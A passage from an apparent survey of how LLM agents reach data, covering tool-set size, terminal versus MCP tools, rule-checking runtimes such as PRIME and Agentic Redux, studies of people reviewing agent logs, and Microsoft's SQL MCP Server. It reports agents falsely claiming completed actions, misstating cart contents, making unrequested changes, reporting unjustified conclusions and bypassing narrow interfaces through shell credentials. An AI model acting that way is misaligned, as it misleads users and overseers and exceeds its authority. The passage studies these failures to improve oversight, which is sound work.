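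Part of the problem is that large sets contain similar tools. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) identifies similarity between options as the main cause of wrong choices, and *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites studies in which accuracy fell when researchers added tools with similar meanings. Small operations can have the same problem. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), expanding a library of scientific primitives from 100 to 500 didn't reliably improve results and sometimes made them worse, partly because near-duplicates crowded out the right tool.

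De Martim's API has about 30 operations, far fewer than the sets that caused the most trouble. But a model could confuse operations with very similar purposes, such as `getValidVersions`, `getApplicableVersions` and `getItemVersions`. Clear descriptions should help. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026), agents coped better with additional tools when the descriptions stated what each tool was for and what constraints its arguments had to meet.

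Having too few tools can also cause problems. Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, kept the functions of a simulated system the same and divided them among different numbers of tools. Nine models small enough to run on local hardware attempted 81 tasks in fields such as smart homes, farming and healthcare, for a total of 8,748 runs:

| Number of tools | Tasks completed | Correct arguments | Runs with no tool call |
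|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 (one per operation) | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4 (one per kind of task) | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2 (one to read, one to change) | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 (everything) | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

Four tools worked best for eight of the nine models. With a single tool, the model has to specify the operation, the object and all the settings in the arguments. In more than a quarter of the single-tool runs, the model gave a final answer without calling the tool. For example, a smart home agent might report that it had locked the doors without having done anything. This failure is easy to detect because the execution log is empty.

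The most fine-grained set, with one tool per operation, resembles a primitive interface, and it did worse than a set of four broader tools, but the number of tools may not be the reason. Turning on a house's night security, one of the tasks, takes eight calls with the fine-grained set and three with the four-tool set, because `set_room_mode` replaces several smaller calls. The developer had therefore already worked out part of the plan, as with Bogliolo's task-specific tools. The measure of correct arguments also penalises plans with many calls, since it counts every argument of a missing call as wrong. The hardest tasks needed nine or ten calls with the fine-grained set, but even the models that made the most calls averaged only 3.7 per task across all the designs.

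Paschalides and colleagues show that small models often fail to finish long sequences of small operations. They did not test stronger models, which might finish these sequences.

### The power of each tool

The largest differences between interfaces appear in a comparison by researchers at the software company ServiceNow. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, gave the same models either existing MCP tools or a terminal in which they could write code and call a service's API directly. The 729 tasks involved three business services and included ordering equipment and updating records. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

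| Service | Number of tools | Success with tools | Success with a terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 18.5% | 77.0% |
| GitLab | 81 | 47.9% | 71.3% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 62.8% | 70.0% |

Three other models showed a similar pattern. Overall, agents with tools completed 33% to 39% of the tasks, depending on the model, and agents with a terminal completed 73% to 79%.

Bechard and colleagues mainly blame missing operations. One agent asked to order an iPad found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it created a support ticket instead. This kind of failure is bad for safety because the agent made a change that nobody had requested. The agent with a terminal sent badly formatted data and tried addresses that didn't exist, but each mistake produced an error message, and it eventually placed the order.

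The seven ERPNext tools came closest to matching the terminal. They can create, read, update or delete any type of record, so each is far more powerful than a typical tool in the other two sets. The services and tasks also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having a few powerful tools instead of many weak ones. It does show that a long list of tools can still lack operations that users need. The researchers used the public tool servers without changing them, but a company could add the missing operations. The results are therefore stronger evidence against incomplete tool sets than against narrow tools.

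The experiment measured completed tasks and not harm, and an agent with a terminal can do as much harm as its credentials allow.

Weak tools also restrict an agent only if it has no other way to reach the data. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents working on a GitHub repository had both MCP tools and a shell. Six runs used only the MCP tools, six used only shell commands, and four called GitHub's web API instead. Telling the agents which interface to use made little difference. After the researchers removed the credentials for the alternative route, all 25 command-line runs with recorded calls used only the command line. In the MCP condition, a few agents still mixed in shell commands or never called an MCP tool. Anyone comparing interfaces should therefore check the logs to see which one each agent used, and those relying on a narrow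 interface for security should remove the other routes.

### Typed inputs

Typed tools usually differ from free queries in both capability and form. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, separated the two by giving agents the same operations either as typed MCP tools or as text commands. Software translated both into the same internal actions and applied the same checks. Six models used them in three simulated environments for household chores, online shopping and science experiments.

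Neither form was consistently better. Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with typed tools and 56.7 with commands on the household chores, but 64.4 with typed tools and 59.5 with commands on the shopping tasks. The form affected which actions the models chose as well as whether they wrote them correctly. For instance, Qwen3-14B clicked on items more often and searched less in the shop when it used typed tools.

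In some of the failures, the model made a good decision but expressed it badly. Shi and colleagues reduced these failures by having the model choose an action first and then write it in the required form. If the written call failed, the model could correct its form but not change the action. This raised scores in all six settings they tried with Gemini 2.5 Flash, by up to 9 points.

So typed inputs don't reliably make an agent more capable. The experiment couldn't measure their main safety benefit, that software can reject malformed calls, because both versions had the same checks. Such checks catch only some mistakes, since a well-formed call can still be the wrong one. In *Querying Databases with Function Calling* (2025), models filled in a structured query tool instead of writing SQL, and the best of eight, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced exactly the expected query 74.3% of the time. The models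 are old, and a query can differ from the expected one and still be right, but the structured format clearly didn't ensure that models chose the right query.

The smart home and industrial tasks give a rough idea of how many failures typed tools leave undetected. With the best set of four typed tools, about 51% of the runs by Paschalides and colleagues failed, but only 11.4% ended in an error such as an invalid call or a crash. Allowing for a few timeouts, roughly three in four failures produced no software error.

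## Tests and proofs of checking an agent's steps against rules

Typed tools leave many failures undetected, so several researchers have built stricter checks that compare an agent's calls, conclusions or changes with rules written in advance. Some of these systems come with proofs that the agent can't break the rules. But an answer can obey every rule and still be wrong, and the few studies of people reviewing agents' work suggest that reviewers often miss such answers.

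The systems in this section mainly limit their agents' authority. The agents can search and reason fairly freely, but ordinary software controls which conclusions they may report or which changes they may make.

### Before, during and after a run

A simple rule for de Martim's legal API would be that every version lookup must carry a date. The check takes a few lines of code:

```python
def undated_lookups(calls):
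    return [c for c in calls
            if c.name == "getValidVersions" and "at" not in c.arguments]
```

Software can apply it at three moments:

- **Before execution**, the agent submits a complete plan, as CaMeLoT requires for CaMeL's programs. The checker sees all the calls together and can reject the plan before anything reads the graph. But it can't check a value that the agent doesn't have yet, such as a date that the plan takes from a court record.
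- **During execution**, the server inspects each call just before running it, with the real arguments. It can refuse an undated lookup and tell the agent what is missing. It doesn't know which calls will follow, so it can't tell whether the agent will later search for court rulings.
- **After execution**, an auditor's software has the whole log with all the results. By then the user may have acted on the answer, and a deleted record is gone.

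None of this helps if the rule doesn't cover the mistake. Imagine a user who writes that a landlord evicted them on 20 May 2001 and that a court heard the case on 3 March 2011, and who asks whether Article 6 of the Brazilian Constitution listed a right to food at the time of the eviction. The agent runs this plan, shown with invented identifiers:

```
1. resolveItemReference(
       referenceText="Article 6, caput of the Brazilian Constitution")
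     -> art6-caput
2. getValidVersions(itemId="art6-caput", at="2011-03-03")
     -> art6-caput-v3
3. getVersionTextUnits(versionId="art6-caput-v3",
       language="pt-BR", aspect="canonical")
     -> "São direitos sociais a educação, a saúde, a alimentação..."
```

The lookup includes a date, so the plan passes at all three moments. But the agent used the hearing date, so it will tell the user that the Constitution listed food (*alimentação*) in 2001, although Amendment 64 added it only in 2010. The plan would also pass a stricter rule requiring the date to appear in the user's question, because both dates appear there. To catch the mistake, a checker would have to understand which date the question is about, which requires a person or another language model.

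The log also doesn't show why the agent sent `2011-03-03`. The model may have mixed up the two dates, or it may have treated the law on the day of the hearing as the law that applied.

### PRIME and its evidence routes

*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies rules to an agent's conclusions instead of its calls. Its agents check whether records meet an organisation's requirements, for example that a software vulnerability report contains enough information for analysts to investigate. Such an agent can accept a report after a required check has failed, or settle for a weaker conclusion when it could have justified the stronger one another way.

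PRIME tries to prevent both mistakes:

1. Before the agent checks anything, a person or a model writes the requirements as evidence routes. Each route is a set of yes-or-no conditions that together justify one conclusion. PRIME records a digital fingerprint of the requirements, so nobody can rewrite them to suit the evidence.
2. The agent chooses which checks to make. A separate program, the runtime, carries them out and marks each condition in a ledger as true, false or unknown.
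3. When the agent asks to report a conclusion, the runtime refuses unless the ledger contains a complete route to it.
4. The runtime also tells the agent which open checks could still justify a stronger conclusion with the calls that remain. If the agent stops early, the runtime can make those checks itself, an option called completion.
5. Fixed templates turn the result into text, so the model has no chance to paraphrase it loosely.

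Conclusions have an order of strength, and a route to a strong conclusion also justifies the weaker ones. If P(d) is the set of routes to conclusion d and z is the ledger, the agent may report

Auth(z) = { c : some d at least as strong as c has a route in P(d) that z establishes in full }.

In Khosravi and Huo's main example, a company accepts a vulnerability report that has a description and meets one of two further requirements. Route A needs a severity rating and an advisory that a curator has reviewed. Route B needs a reference to a published advisory, with a URL. A review might go like this:

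| Check | Result | Route A | Route B | Strongest conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | True | Open | Open | "Has a description" |
| Severity rating | True | Open | Open | "Has a description" |
| Curator review | False | Failed | Open | "Has a description" |
| Published advisory | True | Failed | Open | "Has a description" |
| URL | True | Failed | Complete | "Ready for investigation" |

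If the agent tries to accept the report after the curator check, the runtime refuses and directs it to the advisory reference.

This example is hypothetical. In the benchmark task it is based on, the advisory check also fails, so only the weakest conclusion is justified. Both failures in that task are artificial. The real advisory had passed its review, but the task requires the review field to equal `True-alt`, a value no record can have.

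### The 480-task test

The benchmark uses public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. An agent scores 33.3, 66.7 or 100 points for a justified conclusion, depending on its strength, and nothing otherwise. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small model from 2024, with up to 20 tool calls per task:

| Agent | Tasks with an unjustified conclusion | Average score |
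|---|---|---|
| Sees the request and the tools | 13.0% | 17.9 |
| Also sees the requirements and its own ledger | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| Runtime refuses unjustified conclusions | 0.0% | 30.1 |
| PRIME, with directions to useful checks | 0.0% | 45.5 |
| PRIME with completion | 0.0% | 59.2 |

Showing the agent the requirements doubled the share of unjustified conclusions, mainly because the agent answered much more often. It reported a conclusion on 99% of the tasks that supported one, up from 59%. In 67 cases it reported a conclusion although its ledger already showed a failed check on every route. This is good evidence that telling a model the rules is no substitute for enforcing them, at least for models of this size. Two other models of similar or smaller size had similar shares of unjustified conclusions, 17.7% and 19.4%.

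PRIME's result of zero is less informative because the experiment could hardly have produced any other result. Khosravi and Huo used the same requirements to run PRIME and to score it, and every check returned the correct value. The 26.7% also depends on how they built the tasks. In 199 of the 480 tasks, they had altered a requirement so that the record couldn't meet it. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often agents overstate their evidence in ordinary work.

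Refusals alone lowered the average score from 38.0 to 30.1, because the agent tended to stop at the first conclusion the runtime would accept. With directions added, completion reached 59.2, the highest possible score on these tasks. However, a simple script with no language model also scored 59.2, so there seems to be little reason to use an agent when a developer knows where each piece of evidence is and can write an exact test for it.

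An agent was more useful when each condition could be in any of three fields and calls were limited. With just enough calls for the shortest route, PRIME scored 51.5, compared with 40.3 for a script that tried the fields in order. With twice as many calls, the script improved to 58.5. PRIME without completion fell to 48.8 because the agent stopped early.

Khosravi and Huo also estimated how well a check after the run could do. A perfect filter would reject every unjustified answer and let the agent answer again as often as it liked. With this filter, the informed agent would have scored at most 43.5, because it could only use the evidence it had already gathered. A filter that sent the agent back for more evidence would presumably do better, and would then be close to PRIME. An imperfect filter, adapted from a system called GLEAN, used a language model to grade each finished run. It accepted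 69 of the 128 unjustified conclusions.

### What PRIME's guarantee needs

Khosravi and Huo prove that the agent can't report a conclusion that the ledger doesn't support, whatever model or prompt the developer uses. This requires a runtime that records results faithfully and templates that express only what the runtime has allowed. The proof doesn't establish that the conclusion is true. Under the same assumptions,

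Pr(the user sees an unjustified conclusion) ≤ Pr(the requirements are wrong) + Pr(the ledger contains a wrong entry).

A separate theorem on missed conclusions shows that PRIME with completion always reaches the strongest justified conclusion if the requirements are correct, every check is exact and reads a known field, and enough calls remain. PRIME may need more calls than the shortest route to that conclusion, because it tries to establish the strongest conclusion first. In one of the paper's examples, two calls would establish the right conclusion, but PRIME needs five because it uses three on a stronger conclusion that turns out to be false.

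Wrong ledger entries become a serious problem when a language model supplies the evidence. In a test of 240 tasks, the model read a text and judged, for example, whether a clinical trial was open only to adults. PRIME reported unjustified conclusions on 4.6% of the tasks and the agent without a gate on 4.2%, so the gate no longer made a measurable difference. About one in ten of the judgments in PRIME's ledger was wrong. Khosravi and Huo then had the same model repeat each judgment in a fresh conversation and accepted only judgments that agreed. This cut the rate of unjustified conclusions to 0.8%, but it also blocked 65 judgments, 46 of them correct, and the average score fell from 57.5 to 55.1.

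Requirements can also be wrong. The researchers had Qwen2.5-32B turn a US regulation on reporting clinical trial results into evidence routes, then used a script to apply them to 1,999 registered trials. In 70 cases, the conclusion was stronger than an independent tracker's verdict, such as that a trial had reported late. Of these, 55 involved a filed certification that can extend the deadline, which the model had left out of the routes. On 600 of the trials, PRIME with completion overstated 3.2% of the cases. An agent without a gate overstated none, but it also missed many justified conclusions. Strictly enforcing a faulty rule can therefore be worse than using a cautious agent that fails to apply it.

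PRIME's method could help with de Martim's hardest case, a plan that is valid but leaves out a necessary step. A legal service could require a dated lookup and a search for binding court rulings before the agent may state what the law was. If the agent skipped the search, the service would refuse to let it answer, which would prevent a fluent wrong answer. But someone would have to write these requirements for every kind of conclusion, which is nearly as much work as writing task-specific tools. The method also doesn't depend on primitives, since a fixed SQL query could do each check equally well.

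### Agentic Redux

The system Sterling (2026) describes in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* controls what agents may change, whereas PRIME controls what an agent may report. An ontology here is a formal description of the things, processes and rules in a field of work.

Sterling starts from a problem that arises only with two or more agents. For example, two agents share a budget of $100,000, and each sees only its own part of the records. One decides to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase alone fits the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000. Database researchers call this write skew.

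In Agentic Redux, the agents can only propose changes. An ordinary program, the "meta-agent", sees the complete state and handles one proposal at a time:

```
candidate = apply(proposal, state)
for rule in rules:
    if rule(candidate) fails:
        log(time, proposal, "rejected" or "escalated", rule)
        return state
log(time, proposal, "approved")
return candidate
```

After the first purchase goes through, the second proposal fails the budget rule, and the state does not change. Rules can also send a proposal to a person instead of rejecting it.

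Sterling analyses this design in the typed lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which every expression has a type. Such a language makes it possible to prove statements about every run of a program. Sterling treats everything unpredictable, including the models' outputs and the order in which agents act, as one arbitrary sequence of inputs. Its main theorem is that if the initial state obeys the rules, so does every state the system can reach, whatever the inputs. This holds because the meta-agent only accepts a state that passes every rule, so no step can lead from a valid state to an invalid one, even if a proposal is hallucinated or maliciously injected. Another theorem establishes that every decision adds exactly one entry to the log and that nothing alters the entry afterwards.

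These results are about the design. Sterling recommends additional monitoring because real software has bugs. A language model generated about 90% of the appendix containing the formal proofs, and Sterling corrected errors in earlier versions.

The theorem applies to domains that a developer can describe with a fixed list of typed data fields, a set of actions, and rules that software can test on the state alone. Sterling provides working code for two such domains. One is the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, where the rules include a limit on how many reports one maintainer receives in a given period. The other is billing for urine drug tests under AHCCCS, a public health programme in Arizona.

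In the billing example, a patient called David hasn't had a positive result for more than 90 days, so the programme covers three detailed tests in 90 days. He takes one on 23 March, which is negative. On 26 March a cheaper screening test detects opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test to confirm the result. The programme won't pay for it, because the positive screening has moved David into a stricter category that allows only one detailed test every seven days. A billing agent that still had the old category would approve the test, but the meta-agent has the current one.

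The guarantee depends on people and on other software. A human expert writes the ontology, and in Sterling's method a language model then derives the agents' roles and the rules from it. Sterling suggests that a person follow a patient or vulnerability through its life cycle to look for missing rules, because the system will enforce a rule even if it is badly written. Other software must correctly record outside events, such as the release of a patch. The human who decides escalated cases may approve a change that breaks a rule, so the theorem holds only if all that person's decisions respect the rules. The proof also assumes that all activity stops while they decide.

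The theorem offers very little for agents that only look things up. The agent in the eviction example changes nothing, so the database obeys every rule throughout, yet the user gets a wrong answer. A designer could treat "report this answer" as a change that needs approval, roughly as PRIME does.

The log is similarly limited, because it doesn't record why an agent proposed an action. Each entry holds a time, the proposed action, the outcome and, for a refusal, the rule that failed. An auditor can therefore find out exactly why the meta-agent rejected a proposal. For an approved proposal, the entry shows only that no rule blocked it.

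### Tools that reject invalid entries

Language models can also write the checks. In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) had a model convert chemistry ontologies into MCP tools. The agent can add to a knowledge graph only through these tools. For example, `create_temperature` accepts a number and a unit and checks both against the ontology before writing anything. If the unit is invalid or a required field is missing, the tool returns an error with an explanation, and the agent can correct the call or look for the missing detail.

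Only the formal part of the ontology becomes a strict check. Comments in ordinary language, such as advice on when to treat two entries as the same thing, go into the agent's prompt as instructions the agent may ignore.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 30 papers about the synthesis of metal–organic polyhedra, which are cage-like molecules. They compared the resulting graph with records that people had prepared by hand. The overall F1 score was 0.826. They then switched off the feedback from the checks:

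| Information extracted | F1 with feedback | F1 without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of the synthesis | 0.843 | 0.572 |
| Chemical building units | 0.771 | 0.768 |
| Characterisation data | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Chemicals used | 0.736 | 0.724 |

Feedback greatly improved the steps but barely changed the rest. Steps must be complete and in the right order. Without feedback, the agent more often misnumbered them, left placeholder values in them or split one step into several.

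Part of this drop may come from the scoring method. The researchers read the graph with fixed queries that find a fact only if the agent stored it in the expected structure, so a correct temperature in the wrong place counts as missing. Switching off the feedback also removed the checks, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of rejecting an entry from the benefit of explaining the rejection. Zhou and colleagues prefer checking entries while the graph is being built to cleaning it up afterwards, but these tests don't compare the two.

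Even with every check in place, about one in six of the values recorded for synthesis steps was wrong. A tool can reject a temperature of 80 kilograms, but it will accept 80 °C when the paper gives 60 °C. Every chemical that the system recorded was correct, but it missed 282 of the 675 in the papers. Checks on new entries can't detect chemicals that the agent never tries to record.

Tools like these could help build a legal graph, a task for which de Martim relies on human curators. For example, they could reject a Version with no start date, but not one with the wrong start date.

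### What people notice in agents' logs

Rules miss many errors, so much of the argument for oversight depends on people finding the rest. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested this most directly in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three studies of 12 people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its plan, actions and screenshots as it works.

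In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer, although a person was supervising each one. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the participants supervising those attempts noticed, but none of them found the right answer. In another task, the log showed that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, and a participant believed it, but the cart contained two. An execution log that ordinary software writes from the actual calls and outputs should prevent such false entries, which is an advantage over an agent's own account of its work.

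In the next study, participants saw a finished run and judged whether the answer was right. They recognised a wrong answer in 9 of 23 reviews with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and in 15 of 23 with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. This is worrying for primitive interfaces, because a log of small, valid calls will usually look reasonable. In the eviction example, a reviewer who follows the calls will see a sensible search, a dated lookup and an official text, but would have a better chance of catching the error if "assumed date: 3 March 2011" appeared next to the question.

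For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a new display based on these results. Participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

In a larger experiment, which used code instead of logs, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026, *Looks Fine to Me*) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

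Visible failures made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the checks had failed on the task just before, but in only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, but the results suggest a problem for any system that stops obvious errors automatically, because its users will rarely see a failure that puts them on their guard. The experiment had no version without automatic checks, so it can't show whether people were less careful because the work had passed them.

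In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed failed runs and found that in 72% of them, the record held evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. The errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 37 of 88 runs from the Who&When collection, Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the error before the step that human reviewers had marked as decisive. The reviewers may still have been right, since the step that settles a failure can come after the one that causes it, but repairing only the marked step may leave the cause in place.

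People and agents also seem to notice different things. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a scientist worked with a team of agents. Between 8% and 18% of all corrections were for errors the scientist caught in someone else's work. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the scientist more often noticed results that made no physical sense, especially in plots. These figures include only corrected errors, so they don't show how many went unnoticed.

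None of these studies measured how a log's length affects the number of errors people find. Some indirect evidence suggests that longer logs are harder to review. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies complained that the full record was wordy and repetitive, and one said that it was hard to go back after missing a point. But shortening the record carries its own risk, because a summary can omit the step that went wrong. A direct test would plant the same error in logs of 5, 20 and 40 calls and compare how often reviewers find it. The results would matter for the choice of interface, since primitives usually produce many short entries where SQL produces a few long ones.

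*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise an agent while it works, because reviewing only its outputs doesn't reliably catch errors. But when an agent makes dozens of small lookups per question, approving every one would take longer than most users would tolerate.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used a language model to search the logs of benchmark runs for specific kinds of behaviour. The search revealed a flaw in the software around one agent that the researchers had missed until after the evaluation. This method can also distinguish between outcomes that receive the same benchmark score, such as an agent declining to answer and one leaking a user's credit card details, which both score zero. The researchers checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand, which shows how often a flag was justified but not how many problems the model missed.

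## How deployed products limit an agent's access to data

Companies had to choose interfaces for their products without waiting for these studies, and they chose very differently. Microsoft gives agents seven typed tools and doesn't let the model write SQL. Vercel deleted most of its agent's specialised tools and gave the model a shell. Cloudflare, Anthropic and Google offer designs between these two. Most public information about how well these products work comes from the companies that sell or promote them, so the figures are closer to case reports than to experiments.

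### Microsoft's seven tools

SQL MCP Server is the clearest primitive interface in commercial use. It belongs to Data API builder, a free program that puts a web API in front of a database. A developer lists the tables, views and stored procedures (routines saved in the database) that the API may use, and Microsoft calls each of these an entity. According to Microsoft's *Data manipulation language (DML) tools in SQL MCP Server*, an agent gets the same seven tools for every database:

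| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `describe_entities` | Lists the entities and what the agent may do with each |
| `read_records` | Filters, sorts and returns rows from one table or view |
| `aggregate_records` | Counts, adds up or averages rows, in groups if needed |
| `create_record` | Adds a row |
| `update_record` | Changes a row, given its primary key (the value that identifies it) |
| `delete_record` | Removes a row, given its primary key |
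| `execute_entity` | Runs a stored procedure |

Suppose a database has a `Films` table in which each row holds the numbers of the director and the cinematographer. The agent could find Bong Joon-ho's later films like this:

```
1. describe_entities(entities=["Films"])
     -> title, year, directorId, cinematographerId
2. read_records(entity="Films", filter="title eq 'Mother'")
     -> two films, from 2009 and 2020, with different directors
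3. read_records(entity="Films",
       filter="directorId eq 17 and year gt 2010")
     -> the later films of director 17
```

The server turns each call into SQL by fixed rules. One more call shows which cinematographers worked with Bong at least twice, a question that the task-specific tool for his films could not answer:

```
aggregate_records(entity="Films", function="count", field="*",
    filter="directorId eq 17", groupby=["cinematographerId"],
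    having={"gte": 2})
```

These tools are much more powerful than most of de Martim's lookups. A filter can combine many conditions with "and" and "or", so one call can express much of what a simple SQL query on one table can. The tool's schema declares the filter only as a "string", so it can't catch a badly written filter, and the server has to parse the text.

Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) gives several reasons for the design, including that long lists of tools fill the model's context and leave less room for reasoning. Because the table's name is an argument, seven tools can be enough even for a database with a thousand tables. The agent still has to learn which tables exist, but it can ask for a list of names and then read the details of only a few. This is a sensible way to save tokens, but it has little to do with safety.

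Another reason is that models make subtle mistakes in complex SQL queries, which are the ones that most need checking. In March 2026 the company called model-written SQL "the SQL injection of the agentic age". The comparison is loose, since SQL injection requires an attacker and a model can write a bad query without one.

Microsoft also wants to hide the database's internal structure from the agent, which makes the agent's work harder. `describe_entities` lists a table's fields only if the developer has entered them in the configuration; otherwise it returns an empty list. In Microsoft's January 2026 example, the response also included each field's data type and marked the primary key. By May the response had neither, although `update_record` and `delete_record` both require the key. The agent has to infer these details from descriptions and error messages, much as the small models in Willison's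 test had to guess column names.

### Fourteen months instead of twelve

The fixed rules for building SQL don't guarantee a right answer, as two examples in Microsoft's *What questions will you ask your data agent?* (2026) show. In the first, a manager asks which active customer brought in the most revenue over the past 12 months. The agent calls `aggregate_records` to total each active customer's revenue and return only the highest. It limits the period with the condition `orderDate ge 2025-01-01`, meaning orders from 1 January 2025 onwards.

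Microsoft published this on 2 March 2026, when the condition covered 14 months. The server would always build the same SQL from the call, and could name the wrong customer each time.

In the second example, the question is which product to discontinue, based on the lowest revenue in the same period among active products in stock. If the view has a row for each order, a product that nobody bought in that period has no rows for it, so it can't appear in the answer even though it sold the least.

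Both calls are illustrations from a blog post, not logs of real agents. But they are valid, and they produce the kind of subtle error that Microsoft hopes to avoid by not letting models write SQL. The query builder prevents invalid joins and syntax errors, but the model still has to interpret "the past 12 months". Microsoft's launch post and documentation include no test results showing how often it does so correctly.

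### From eight tools to six, then seven

Microsoft's first public attempt was much less cautious. *Introducing MSSQL MCP Server (Preview)* (Vijayraghavan, 2025) presented an open-source sample with eight tools to list, describe, create and drop tables, create indexes, and insert, read and update data. The agent could therefore drop a whole table, although it had no tool for deleting a single row. Read-only mode was off by default.

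According to Glama's *mcp-server-mssql*, a later copy of the sample accepts `SELECT` queries and includes a security fix for `SELECT ... INTO`, which creates a new table. MAP has the weakness that this fix addresses, because it treats every statement beginning with `SELECT` as a read.

Microsoft removed the sample in June 2026 with the note "Removed unsafe MCP sample", but other people's copies are still available. Strac's *Azure SQL MCP Server* (2026) reports that customers kept finding the sample and mistaking it for the recommended product, and that one of its two versions had no read-only mode. Strac sells a product that controls agents' access to databases, so it benefits from making the risks sound serious, but Microsoft also called the sample unsafe, which supports Strac's account.

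The replacement took away the model's SQL and with it the ability to count:

| | Sample, June 2025 | SQL MCP Server, January 2026 | SQL MCP Server since 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tools | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Model writes `SELECT` queries | Yes | No | No |
| Agent can create or drop tables | Yes | No | No |
| Agent can run stored procedures | No | Yes | Yes |
| Database can count for the agent | Yes, in a query | Only through a view or stored procedure | Yes |

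With the six tools, an agent had to read every late order to count them, unless a developer had prepared a view or procedure that did so. For 50,000 late orders at 100 per page, this took 500 calls, and the model had to keep track of the total itself. Ranking 10,000 nodes with a one-hop lookup has the same problem.

Jerry Nixon, the Microsoft program manager for Data API builder, proposed a counting tool in the GitHub issue *add aggregate_records DML tool to MCP server*. The issue gives two questions that the tool should answer: how many products there are and which is the most expensive. It describes such questions as among the most common. The old tools could find the most expensive product by sorting on price and asking for one row, but they had no good way to count. DreamFactory, which makes a competing product, also added an aggregation tool in March 2026.

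With only six tools, an agent couldn't answer one of the first questions people ask about a database. Designers could have discovered this before release by testing the tools on a list of ordinary questions, as database theory suggests. Only one tool was missing, so the episode doesn't show that small sets inevitably grow into SQL.

Microsoft's new tool made the interface much more powerful but gave agents no new authority, because an agent may aggregate only the entities and fields that it may already read. The change may protect privacy a little, since the model can now see a total instead of 50,000 customers' orders. However, a single call can put a heavier load on the database, so Microsoft lets developers set a time limit of 1 to 600 seconds.

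In early November 2026, the newest version of Data API builder on Microsoft's release list was 2.1.5, from 1 October. *Data API builder 2.1.5* (Robles, 2026) lists support for new data types and stricter checks on who may connect to the MCP endpoint, but no new data tool, so the standard set has apparently stayed at seven tools since version 2.0.

### Joins and stored procedures

The seven tools still can't join tables. Suppose a user asks how much customers in Ohio spent this year, when the `Customers` table has the states and the `Orders` table has the amounts. The agent can fetch the Ohio customers, but it then has to put thousands of customer IDs into a filter or add up the orders itself.

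Microsoft acknowledges that joins are common, and recommends that developers create a view or a stored procedure for questions that need them. With a view that shows each order next to the customer's state, the agent needs only one call to `aggregate_records`. The same view works for questions about Texas, last year or the average order. This is a useful compromise between primitives and task-specific tools, because the developer decides once how to join the tables and the agent can still choose what to ask.

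Since version 2.0, developers can also register a stored procedure as a separate tool with its own name, as Microsoft's *What's new in Data API builder version 2.0* (2026) explains. A procedure such as `get_book_by_id` works like Bogliolo's task-specific tools. Companies can add any number of these tools to the seven standard ones, or switch off the standard ones and offer only these. A stored procedure can do anything its author wrote into it, so one that runs SQL it receives as text gives the agent a free-query interface.

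Microsoft keeps to a few tools in some products, but its Azure MCP Server, which manages cloud services, has 276 tools for 57 services, according to C# Corner's *Microsoft Announces Azure MCP Server 2.0 Stable Release for Enterprise AI Automation*.

### Few tools with wide access

SQL MCP Server gives developers good control over what an agent may do. A developer can define roles and decide which rows and fields each role may see. In Microsoft's example, anonymous users can read a product's name and price but not its cost. The server applies these permissions to every tool, and an agent never sees a tool that the developer has switched off.

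However, many of the defaults are permissive:

- **Existing APIs.** If a company already uses Data API builder, upgrading to version 1.7 or later gives it a working MCP server with no further steps, according to Microsoft. Agents can then use every entity that the developer hasn't excluded, with the permissions that the company originally chose for ordinary applications.
- **No login.** Since version 2.0, new configurations treat every caller as anonymous unless the developer sets up authentication.
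- **New tables.** A developer can expose tables by pattern, such as every table whose name starts with `dbo.`. The server applies the pattern again each time it starts, so if somebody adds `dbo.Salaries`, agents may be able to reach it after the next restart.
- **Every table.** The ready-made container for version 2.0 includes a configuration that exposes every table in every schema, as Nixon (2026), in *My Favorite Undocumented Feature in SQL MCP Server*, explains. The user only has to supply the database's address and credentials.

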